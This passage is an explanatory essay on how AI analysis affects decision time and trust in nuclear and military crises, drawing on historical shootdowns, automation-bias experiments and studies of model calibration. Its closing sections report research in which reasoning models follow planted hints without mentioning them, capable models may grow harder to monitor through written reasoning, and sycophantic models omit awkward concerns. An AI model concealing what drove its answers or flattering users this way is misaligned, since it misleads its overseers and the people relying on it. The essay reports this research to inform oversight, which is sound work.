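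The popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. At least three levels of command were above his centre, and Soviet plans called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. That policy gave his superiors time to find the mistake too.

### Flight PS752

On the morning of 8 January 2020, hours after Iran's attack on Ain al-Asad, an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, killing all 176 people on board. The crew was expecting the Americans to retaliate. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

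Iran's Civil Aviation Organization described the errors in its final report of March 2021. The crew had moved its missile unit and failed to realign the radar, which was then off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran therefore looked like something flying towards the city. The operator tried to report the target, got no answer and fired without the permission his rules required. He fired a second missile about half a minute later.

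Iran had left its airspace open, and other airliners had taken off safely that morning. Tehran's air traffic controllers knew what the aircraft was, but the operator didn't reach anyone who could tell him. Software that compared radar tracks with civilian flight data might have prevented the disaster, where a faster missile system would not have. But the misaligned radar would have given that software the wrong position too.

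### Can faster analysis buy time?

The argument that AI gives leaders more time is strongest in slow crises. Suppose analysts need a day to compare new satellite images of fifty Russian bases with older ones, and software needs an hour. NATO then learns most of a day earlier whether the forty vehicles near Estonia are part of a wider movement. Its leaders could use that time to order more images or speak to Moscow.

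Leaders could also use AI to understand an adversary better. Wheeler and Holmes think it could help leaders recognise an adversary's fear, and they also suggest using it to work through more scenarios and identify the other side's red lines, as Luba Zatsepina explains in *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026). Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* stresses that they want AI to complement human judgement, since a machine cannot feel the fear or trust that affects leaders in a crisis. This kind of analysis could have helped Kennedy's advisers during their six days, but it would do little for a president with seven minutes to decide.

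Faster processing of a missile warning may not leave leaders more time to decide. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, describe the extra time some people expect as an illusion. A system can be highly accurate in tests and still make a rare, disastrous mistake, sometimes one that no person would make. Its users therefore have to check its warning, and the more opaque the system is, the longer the check will take. The check may use up all the minutes gained, or more.

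This is a good objection to an AI system that merges every sensor into one assessment, but a weaker one to software that speeds up one sensor and leaves the others separate. In November 1979 officers noticed the first contradictions in less than a minute because they could look at the satellite and radar data themselves, without having to understand NORAD's computers. Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if the display had shown a sophisticated AI assessment. Calling NORAD would have been little help if nobody there knew how the system had produced the assessment.

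The opposing view is that organisations use the time AI saves to act sooner. The best evidence comes from the fighting in Gaza. Anonymous Israeli sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that automation had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One of these sources, quoted by Amoroso and colleagues, spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Officers felt pressure to keep up with the machine, so analysts had less time for each target, even though faster software could have let them study each one more closely. Haste can also make people more likely to trust a machine.

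The decision to start a war is different because leaders don't have to make it many times a day. But they can still feel pressure to hurry if an adversary may be about to attack.

### The fear of being struck first

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained this pressure with an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both may only want the burglar to leave, but either may still shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot or expects to be shot.

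Better surveillance can make this worse. Suppose a state would lose 100 units in a war the enemy starts, 60 in a war it starts itself, and nothing if there is peace. If p is the chance that the enemy is about to strike, the expected loss from waiting is 100p, so striking first looks better only when p is above 60%. Now suppose AI finds most of the enemy's missile launchers, so that a first strike would destroy them and cut the state's own losses to 20. Striking first then looks better once p passes 20%.

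The enemy can do the same calculation. It sees that the state now has less reason to wait, so it considers an attack more likely and becomes readier to strike first. The state notices this, and p rises again. This can happen even if both sides prefer peace throughout. The model leaves out morality, law and the chance that the crisis will pass. Real leaders weigh these too, but they have to worry about whether the other side is doing the same.

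Mobile missile launchers and submarines survive mainly by hiding, and AI is well suited to searching huge numbers of images and sensor readings for them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that autonomous systems able to attack nuclear forces could undermine a state's confidence that it can retaliate. Manpreet Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* raises the same concern about AI in intelligence and targeting. Nobody outside governments can say how well such searches work, and states can use decoys, tunnels and deep water against them. But a state that fears this capability may hurry even if its rival doesn't have it. It might keep missiles on higher alert or allow lower-ranking officers to launch them, and either step would leave less time to correct a mistake.

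Surveillance can also calm a crisis, since the images that help an attacker find a launcher can also show that the launcher hasn't left its base. This works best when neither side could use its surveillance to disarm the other.

Europe had a similar problem in 1914, when railways had shortened mobilisation from months to days or weeks and left diplomats much less time. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia's army was ready, so a Russian head start threatened that plan. After Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, Germany gave it twelve hours to stop and then declared war on 1 August.

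### When two systems respond to each other

Automated self-defence could leave leaders no time to decide. Suppose two states routinely patrol the same strait with uncrewed aircraft. State A's software jams any radar that tracks its aircraft closely. State B's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and launches interceptors. State A's software treats the launch as an attack and fires at the launch site. If each reaction takes five seconds, State A's missiles are heading for State B's territory within 15 seconds of the radar contact.

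The people who wrote each rule may have thought it was defensive. Each state could also test its own software thoroughly without finding the problem, because it appears only when the two systems interact. Officers on both sides would have to understand what was happening, get permission to stop it and reach each other within those 15 seconds. It would also be difficult to establish who was legally responsible for the result.

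No known war has started this way, but a milder version has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, automated selling helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. US regulators found that prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in one stock-index future for five seconds. An exchange can impose a pause on everyone who trades there, but two hostile states have no authority above them that could make both pause.

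People on each side may hesitate where software would not, and they may recognise signals that software would miss. Assaad and Williams cite a wargame by Wong and colleagues in which AI-enabled systems were poor at understanding human signals of deterrence, which made escalation more likely. A wargame can't show how often real systems would fail in this way, but this one revealed a fault that developers should test for.

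Zatsepina argues that different ideas of deterrence would make such misreadings more likely. She starts from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought that nuclear weapons make states cautious because any leader can work out how much damage a nuclear war would do. She concludes that more AI would not bring similar stability under current conditions. Russian thinking gives more weight to coercive threats, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation than Western thinking does. Russia might move missiles as a warning, and a Western AI system might classify the movement as preparation for attack. This could happen even if the software worked as intended and each government thought it was behaving defensively.

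Her analysis is conceptual, and she does not claim to know how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. She also argues that the stabilising uses need transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals rarely have. This is convincing for shared tools, but a state can check its own warnings more carefully without its rival's trust.

Automation may sometimes reduce the pressure to hurry. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. If contact with them failed and nuclear weapons had exploded, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit the order to fire. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait for proof of an attack. Blair was uneasy about relying on so few people and so much automation to order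 a launch. Perimeter might have given a Soviet leader more time, but it also created a new way for a nuclear war to start by mistake.

### Protecting time to deliberate

AI is most likely to give leaders more time when analysis is the slow part of the process and their forces can survive an attack. This fits a military build-up near Estonia much better than a missile warning. If a state fears losing its weapons or has automated its response, faster analysis is more likely to make it act sooner. The same software can therefore have opposite effects in two countries, or in one country before and after its rival buys a better surveillance system.

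Removing the deadline where possible would be the most useful reform. A nuclear state with submarines that can survive an attack could plan to retaliate after confirmed explosions instead of launching on warning. It might lose its land-based missiles, and critics reasonably worry that an attack could also destroy the communications needed to order a response. Protecting those communications would probably give a president more time than any improvement in analysis, since AI could save at most three minutes of Blair's timeline.

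For shorter warnings, governments should keep at least one source of evidence outside the AI system and require staff to consult it before they advise an attack. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the bombers. Until then, they had been told to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. NORAD also added a display showing what it was sending to other command posts and stopped using the attack format for its test message. Any military adopting AI could copy these simple changes.

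Podvig also suggests giving operators a checklist option for not trusting the system. In 1980 they had clear procedures for calling larger conferences but no quick way to say that the display made no sense and should be ignored. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) makes meaningful human control the first of its five principles for using AI in this field. The June alarms show why that control has to include the authority to stop a procedure, since people were in charge throughout and still took 33 minutes.

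Leaders can also approve protective steps in advance, such as moving troops away from a threatened base, so that they don't have to choose between attacking and doing nothing. They should prefer steps that the other side is unlikely to mistake for preparations for an attack. Starting bomber engines was reversible, but journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own. A US defence official could only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

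Rivals could reduce that danger by agreeing to keep automated systems apart, or by having them wait for a person's approval before firing across a border. They also need a quick way to tell each other about a malfunction. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). Such a message could help in a crisis that lasts hours, but it would arrive too late to stop the two systems in the strait unless their owners had already built in a pause.

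## How do people misread or over-trust what a system tells them?

Suppose NATO's software estimates a 12% chance that Russia will attack Estonia within thirty days. An adviser might misunderstand the figure, perhaps by mistaking it for the system's confidence that it has counted Russian vehicles correctly. She might accept it without checking (automation bias), or dismiss it even though it is better than her own estimate (algorithm aversion). A general warning to be sceptical of AI could reduce automation bias, but it might increase algorithm aversion, and it would not help an adviser who has misunderstood the figure.

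### A "serious possibility" of invasion

Intelligence agencies had trouble conveying odds long before they used AI. In March 1951 the American agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, whose communist government had broken with Moscow. The agencies concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, described what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability*.

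A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the official because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had all approved the same sentence without noticing that they disagreed about the forecast.

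No invasion took place, but that didn't show who had been right, because an event with a 65% chance still fails to happen about one time in three.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave each phrase a numerical range. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious". Some colleagues liked the table, some laughed at it, and others objected that it gave language a false precision. Kent gave up on making it official.

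Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, tested how well people agreed on such phrases by surveying 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts' answers show that some phrases work much better than others:

| Phrase | Kent's figure | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 93% | 90% | 99% |
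| Probably | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20% | 85% |
| Possibly | None | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | None | 60% | 49% |

Most answers for "serious possibility" fell between 25% and 95%, which makes the phrase almost useless as a forecast. Wark also found that policy officers consistently read lower odds into these phrases than analysts did. When an analyst writes "highly likely" to mean 90%, a policy officer may take it to mean 80%.

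A language model that drafts an assessment could make this problem worse, because it learned phrases like "a real possibility" from writers who used them inconsistently. If it replaces a warning model's 12% with that phrase, the adviser can't recover the figure from the text.

### What a percentage measures

Giving the number avoids this ambiguity, but readers can still misunderstand what it measures. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, ran a naval war game in which two AI advisers recommended how many aircraft to send to attack and to defend. Half of the 26 players also saw a confidence score with each recommendation. The researchers calculated the score from the probability that the software assigned to choosing that action, so a high score did not mean the action was likely to succeed.

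The same confusion could easily arise over Estonia. A computer-vision model may be 90% confident that a shape is an armoured vehicle, while a forecasting model gives a 12% chance of attack. If a briefing reads only "the system is 90% confident", a hurried reader may take 90% as the chance of attack.

A percentage can also hide why the answer is uncertain. Kent gave the example of an officer briefing others on a foreign airfield. Somebody knows whether it is a military airfield, even if the officer has to infer it from photographs. But possibly nobody knows whether the other country will lengthen the runways, because its government may not have decided. In a crisis, if Moscow has already decided whether to attack, NATO needs better intelligence about that decision. If Moscow hasn't decided, NATO's own actions may change the odds, so a forecast of 12% may be out of date as soon as NATO acts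 on it.

### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their movements to the crew. Aegis also recorded its data, so investigators could compare what the screens had shown with what the crew had reported.

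The crew first misunderstood a real signal. Aircraft transmit identification codes, and one operator briefly saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had selected the airliner on his display, but the equipment that read the codes did not follow it automatically and was still pointed at the airfield. The airliner transmitted only a code of the kind civilian aircraft use.

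From then on, the operators believed they were tracking a fighter. Shortly before the captain fired, one of them called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own display showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console, but he passed the report on instead. He said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them."

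Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously changes new information to fit what he expects. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that he had confused the aircraft's altitude with its distance, which really was decreasing.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. The large screens he was using couldn't show altitude. The aircraft had not answered repeated warnings, and it was flying towards him from an airfield that Iran's air force also used.

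American officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the crew would still have had to treat an unidentified aircraft as possibly hostile. Both men were judging their own navy, but Fogarty's point is hard to dismiss because the recordings show the aircraft climbing throughout.

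*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the case as an example of algorithm aversion and states that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The investigation contradicts this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. It tracked the airliner's position and altitude correctly, and people had to work out what the aircraft was. There is also no sign that anyone read the correct altitude and decided not to believe it. The crew trusted one another's spoken reports and did not check them against the machine.

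### The Patriot shootdowns

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American crews made nearly the opposite mistake. US Army units were using Patriot, a highly automated system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot unit destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, according to FlightGlobal (2004).

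The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. John Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. Instead, Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

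Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the army had trained them to do. Their training consisted largely of routine drills, and the army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some had lost the skills needed to track all the aircraft around them.

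The operators also had little else to check the software against. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The board also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and sometimes even to its own headquarters. By contrast, the officers who doubted NORAD's display in 1979 could look directly at data from the satellites and radars.

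Patriot's record in Iraq also shows why a low base rate matters. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles. American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But they fired at only 11 targets in total, according to Hawley, so 18% of their targets were friendly. An operator who knew this would have had good reason to doubt an alarm, even from a system that was almost always right about the aircraft passing overhead.

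It makes little sense to tell users how much to trust a system as a whole, because it may be reliable at one task and unreliable at another. Aegis gave the crew good evidence of Flight 655's altitude but could not identify the type of aircraft, and more trust in the system might have saved the airliner. Patriot was good at intercepting missiles but could mistake a jet for one, and less trust in it might have saved the Tornado. Similarly, software that accurately counts vehicles near Estonia may be poor at inferring why they are there, so its record on counting should not make an adviser more confident in its warning of an attack.

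People can also misread a system that belongs to somebody else. In a third incident in 2003, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the F-16 fired on the radar. The Defense Science Board says the attackers believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile system. A government facing an adversary's automated forces would have a similar problem. If an adversary's drone jammed a radar, officials would have to decide whether someone had ordered the jamming or the software had malfunctioned. Treating a malfunction as a deliberate attack could start a war, but an adversary could also pretend that a deliberate attack was a malfunction.

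### Testing trust with pictures of aircraft

Accidents show how such mistakes can happen, but not how common they are. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured this in a 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the cities of China and Russia.

Each participant had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They learned to compare the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail, then practised five times with feedback. In the ten main trials, they had seven or ten seconds for each picture, which the researchers had partly obscured. After their first answer, most received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI system or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser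 as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among the most experienced. Few participants had much technical knowledge, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

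Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the original study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Only about half of those trials involved wrong advice. For these alone, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and experience of AI, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

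The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have a good reason to take advice. The gap in taking advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. But the study can't show that military training caused the difference, because West Point selects its students and the cadets answered three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar.

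Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, the cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful because the paper describes an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis seems to include many in which the AI agreed. The cadets received AI advice in roughly 520 of their easier trials, and the analysis covers 516. If trials with agreement were included, a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The figures for automation bias are less affected because they count people who switched to a wrong answer.

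The cadets paid more attention than the public to what the researchers told them about testing. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6% of the time when told it was still being tested. The public changed theirs 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told, but responding this way makes officers safer only if the assurances about testing are true. In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was no more accurate, because the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right.

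Paul Lushenko has studied attitudes to AI in the American military. To find out what makes military personnel trust it in the "war room", he used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to see which ones affect people's answers. According to Kahn and colleagues, his work, some of it with Robert Sparrow, shows that some military participants trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. Similarly, the West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers, and less likely to think it more accurate than people. These attitudes are encouraging, but officers who favour careful oversight in a survey may not have time for it in a crisis.

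### Pathologists with ten seconds

Medicine offers better evidence on time pressure, because researchers can test experts on work they do every day. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in front of them. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

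The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But Rosbach and colleagues also found that in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 other cases, the AI helped an expert correct a mistake.

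Time pressure made the mistakes from automation bias larger but not more frequent. The researchers counted 19 cases in 280 estimates both with and without the time limit, but the average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were hurried. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its answer, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

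The rise in reliance is the firmer result, because it draws on nearly all the estimates and was statistically significant. The difference in the size of the mistakes comes from only 19 cases in each condition, so the researchers present it as a description, not a tested effect. Some of the 38 cases may not have been automation bias, because an expert might have given a different answer two weeks later even if they hadn't used AI. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it can't show how often this happened.

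More experienced participants relied on the AI less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Using the AI also tended to raise participants' confidence, so an adviser's confidence in an AI-assisted assessment may be a poor guide to whether the assessment is right.

### From short tasks to a decision on war

The experiments show that trained people sometimes abandon a correct judgement because a machine contradicts it, and that they may rely on the machine more when they are hurried. But they don't show that a president would accept bad advice from AI 7% or 8% of the time, because the rates depend heavily on the task. A decision on war differs from the tasks in the experiments in ways that could raise or lower them.

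In the easier aircraft trials, participants could check the advice by looking carefully at the picture, but a president has no picture that shows whether Moscow intends to attack. People who can't check a machine's answer may rely on it more, or may accept it only when it supports what they already believe. Participants also had no reason to hope that a particular aircraft was hostile, whereas a leader may already want to strike or badly want to avoid a war.

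Leaders also usually have more than ten seconds, and they have advisers who can disagree with the machine and with each other, so they should be less likely to accept its output unchecked. But advisers can pass on a machine's mistake, just as the *Vincennes*'s officers passed on an operator's. If an analyst accepts a wrong forecast and three officials repeat it, the president may act on an error caused by automation bias without having used the software. Experiments on individuals can't measure this, and Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams instead.

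Leaders also can't easily learn from experience how much to trust a system. Players in Parakh and Feigh's study learned the result of each game within seven minutes, but they still often couldn't tell which decisions had caused a bad outcome. They tended to blame one of the two AI advisers, then changed their strategy in ways that had little to do with the real problem. The sample was small, and all the players were video gamers. Still, if people struggle to assign blame after a seven-minute game, a government will find it much harder after a crisis that lasts months and involves dozens of sources of advice.

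The experiments by Kahn and colleagues also tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they failed to act because the system gave no warning, an error that matters greatly before a war. A warning system monitoring a peaceful border would correctly report no attack day after day, and its users could come to treat the lack of warnings as proof of safety. Earlier research by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, suggests that this danger is real, because people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

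## What can a user learn by questioning the system?

Suppose the estimate for Estonia jumps. NATO's software now gives a 79% chance that Russia will attack within thirty days, and an adviser has an hour before she briefs a minister. She can't check the forecast against the future, but she can find out how the software arrived at it. This is querying, and she needs answers to six questions:

- Which observations moved the estimate, and by how much?
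- How old are those observations?
- Do any of them come from the same source?
- What else would explain them?
- What evidence would reverse the judgement?
- Where has the system failed before?

### How 79% becomes 38%

The software started from a 2% chance of attack and raised it because of three indicators: a satellite image of armoured vehicles near the border, an allied intelligence service's report of a build-up there, and an intercepted order cancelling soldiers' leave. Each indicator has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the indicator is before an attack than at other times. The developers set the ratios at 10 for the image, 6 for the report and 3 for the cancelled leave.

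In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is simple multiplication. A 2% chance means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying this by 10, 6 and 3 gives odds of 3.67, or a 79% chance.

The multiplication is valid only if the indicators are independent, meaning that a mistake or coincidence behind one would not also produce another. The adviser asks where the ally's report came from and learns that it was based on the same satellite pass, so it adds no new observation. If the software counts the pass only once, as a factor of 10, the odds are 0.0204 × 10 × 3, or 0.61, and the chance of attack is about 38%.

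That figure is based on the assumption that the ally's analyst added nothing. If she noticed something in the picture that the software missed, her report might warrant a ratio of 1.5, which would bring the estimate to 48%.

The other questions can matter just as much:

| Assumptions | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| Three independent indicators | 79% |
| Satellite pass counted once | 38% |
| Pass counted once, starting from 5% instead of 2% | 61% |
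| Pass counted once, starting from 0.5% | 13% |
| Pass counted once, and an announced exercise cuts the image's ratio to 2 | 11% |

A state can use an exercise as cover, so the exercise doesn't cut the ratio to 1. If the image is six days old, the vehicles may have gone back to barracks, and a new image would be the obvious way to test the judgement. The adviser should ask what the software would report if the new image showed an empty field. If the answer is still 79%, the estimate doesn't depend on the vehicles in the way the briefing implies.

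### Tracing the estimate back to its evidence

Links to source documents let the adviser see an observation's date, origin and original wording. She could find the shared satellite pass this way if the ally's report identifies its source. Intelligence services are often reluctant to reveal sources, even to allies. A link can't show that a document is true, since an adversary may have planted it. If a language model wrote the briefing, it may have produced a plausible sentence and attached a document on the same subject without using it, so someone has to read the document.

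Feature attribution calculates how far each input pushed the result up or down. For the simple model above, the calculation is exact. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying ratios becomes adding their logarithms, the image accounts for 44% of the rise, the ally's report for 35% and the cancelled leave for 21%. These figures describe the software correctly but don't reveal the double counting, and may even hide it by presenting three separate pieces of evidence. For large neural networks, attributions are usually approximations, and how the credit is divided between inputs that tend to appear together can depend on the method.

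A counterfactual test changes an input and runs the software again. If the adviser deletes the satellite image, the estimate falls only to 27%, because the ally's report still counts. If she deletes everything that came from the satellite pass, it falls to 6%. The second test shows how heavily the forecast relies on one pass, but to run it she would have to know that the ally's report came from the same pass. Counterfactual tests can establish what the software would do with different evidence, but not what Russia would do.

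Together, these methods work well on a statistical warning model, whose inputs someone has listed in advance. A language model given 300 cables has no such list, so users tend to ask it directly how sure it is and why.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A language model answers a question about its confidence by generating more text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". Testing is needed to find out whether the number it gives is reliable.

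ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the replies with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averages the results. Lower is better. A 79% forecast of an attack that never comes would score 0.62, and a 38% forecast would score 0.14. Someone who guesses at random among four options, and honestly states 25% each time, averages 0.1875.

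The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models at the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence for a gap between accuracy and calibration, since the two models tied to three decimal places. The five poor scores are stronger evidence, because some of those models were reasonably accurate.

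A quarter of the questions were about details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. The models mostly stated 25% confidence, which was sensible, but with four options to choose from, 25% is the obvious number for "I don't know". There is no such obvious number for a question about Moscow's intentions.

Good calibration isn't enough either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence, but this wouldn't help a user tell which answers are wrong.

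Smaller models, which a military might choose because they run on its own computers, can be much worse at stating how confident they should be. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) report nearly maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. However, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Developers with access to that activity could use the signal to correct the stated figure, but an adviser typing questions can't see it.

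### Asking a model for its reasons

The adviser might next ask the model why it concluded that an attack was likely. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways the model's explanation can be unfaithful. It can include reasons that played no part in the conclusion, or leave out factors that did.

Researchers test for omissions in a model's explanations by asking it the same question twice, the second time with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as attributing that answer to an authority. If the model switches to the hinted answer but explains it only with facts about the subject, it has left out the hint that caused the switch. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces this method to earlier work in which models' explanations never mentioned the planted influence.

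Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers hoped that this reasoning would be more honest, and it is, but it still often leaves out what influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The reply users see may be less complete than the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available reasoning models had followed a misleading hint. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, with rates ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

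These tests used exam questions with artificial hints, and nobody knows how often the same thing happens in intelligence work. But real briefings are full of accidental hints. A file might include a minister's speech calling an attack inevitable, and the model's answer could depend on that speech even though its explanation mentioned only vehicles and fuel.

Another way to test an explanation is to interfere with it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments that cut a model's reasoning short or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes a test that an adviser could run herself. She changes the factor that the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. If the model named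 the cancelled leave as decisive but still predicts an attack in a fresh session that omits it, she should distrust the explanation. If the prediction changes, the cancelled leave mattered, though other factors may have mattered too.

Müller and colleagues worry most about what the model never considered, because users may have no way to see it. They suggest making the model list the factors it used and comparing its explanation with its internal reasoning. The list is also generated text, so it may not be accurate. The comparison is worth making, but it may become less useful as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, partly because they can do more reasoning without writing it down.

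### When the user wants a particular answer

A user's questions can also change the system's answers, because language models tend to go along with what the user seems to believe. Researchers call this sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms, including matching the user's certainty, dropping a well-reasoned position under pressure and leaving out awkward concerns. Omission is probably the most dangerous form when a system is advising on war, because nothing in the text shows that it happened.

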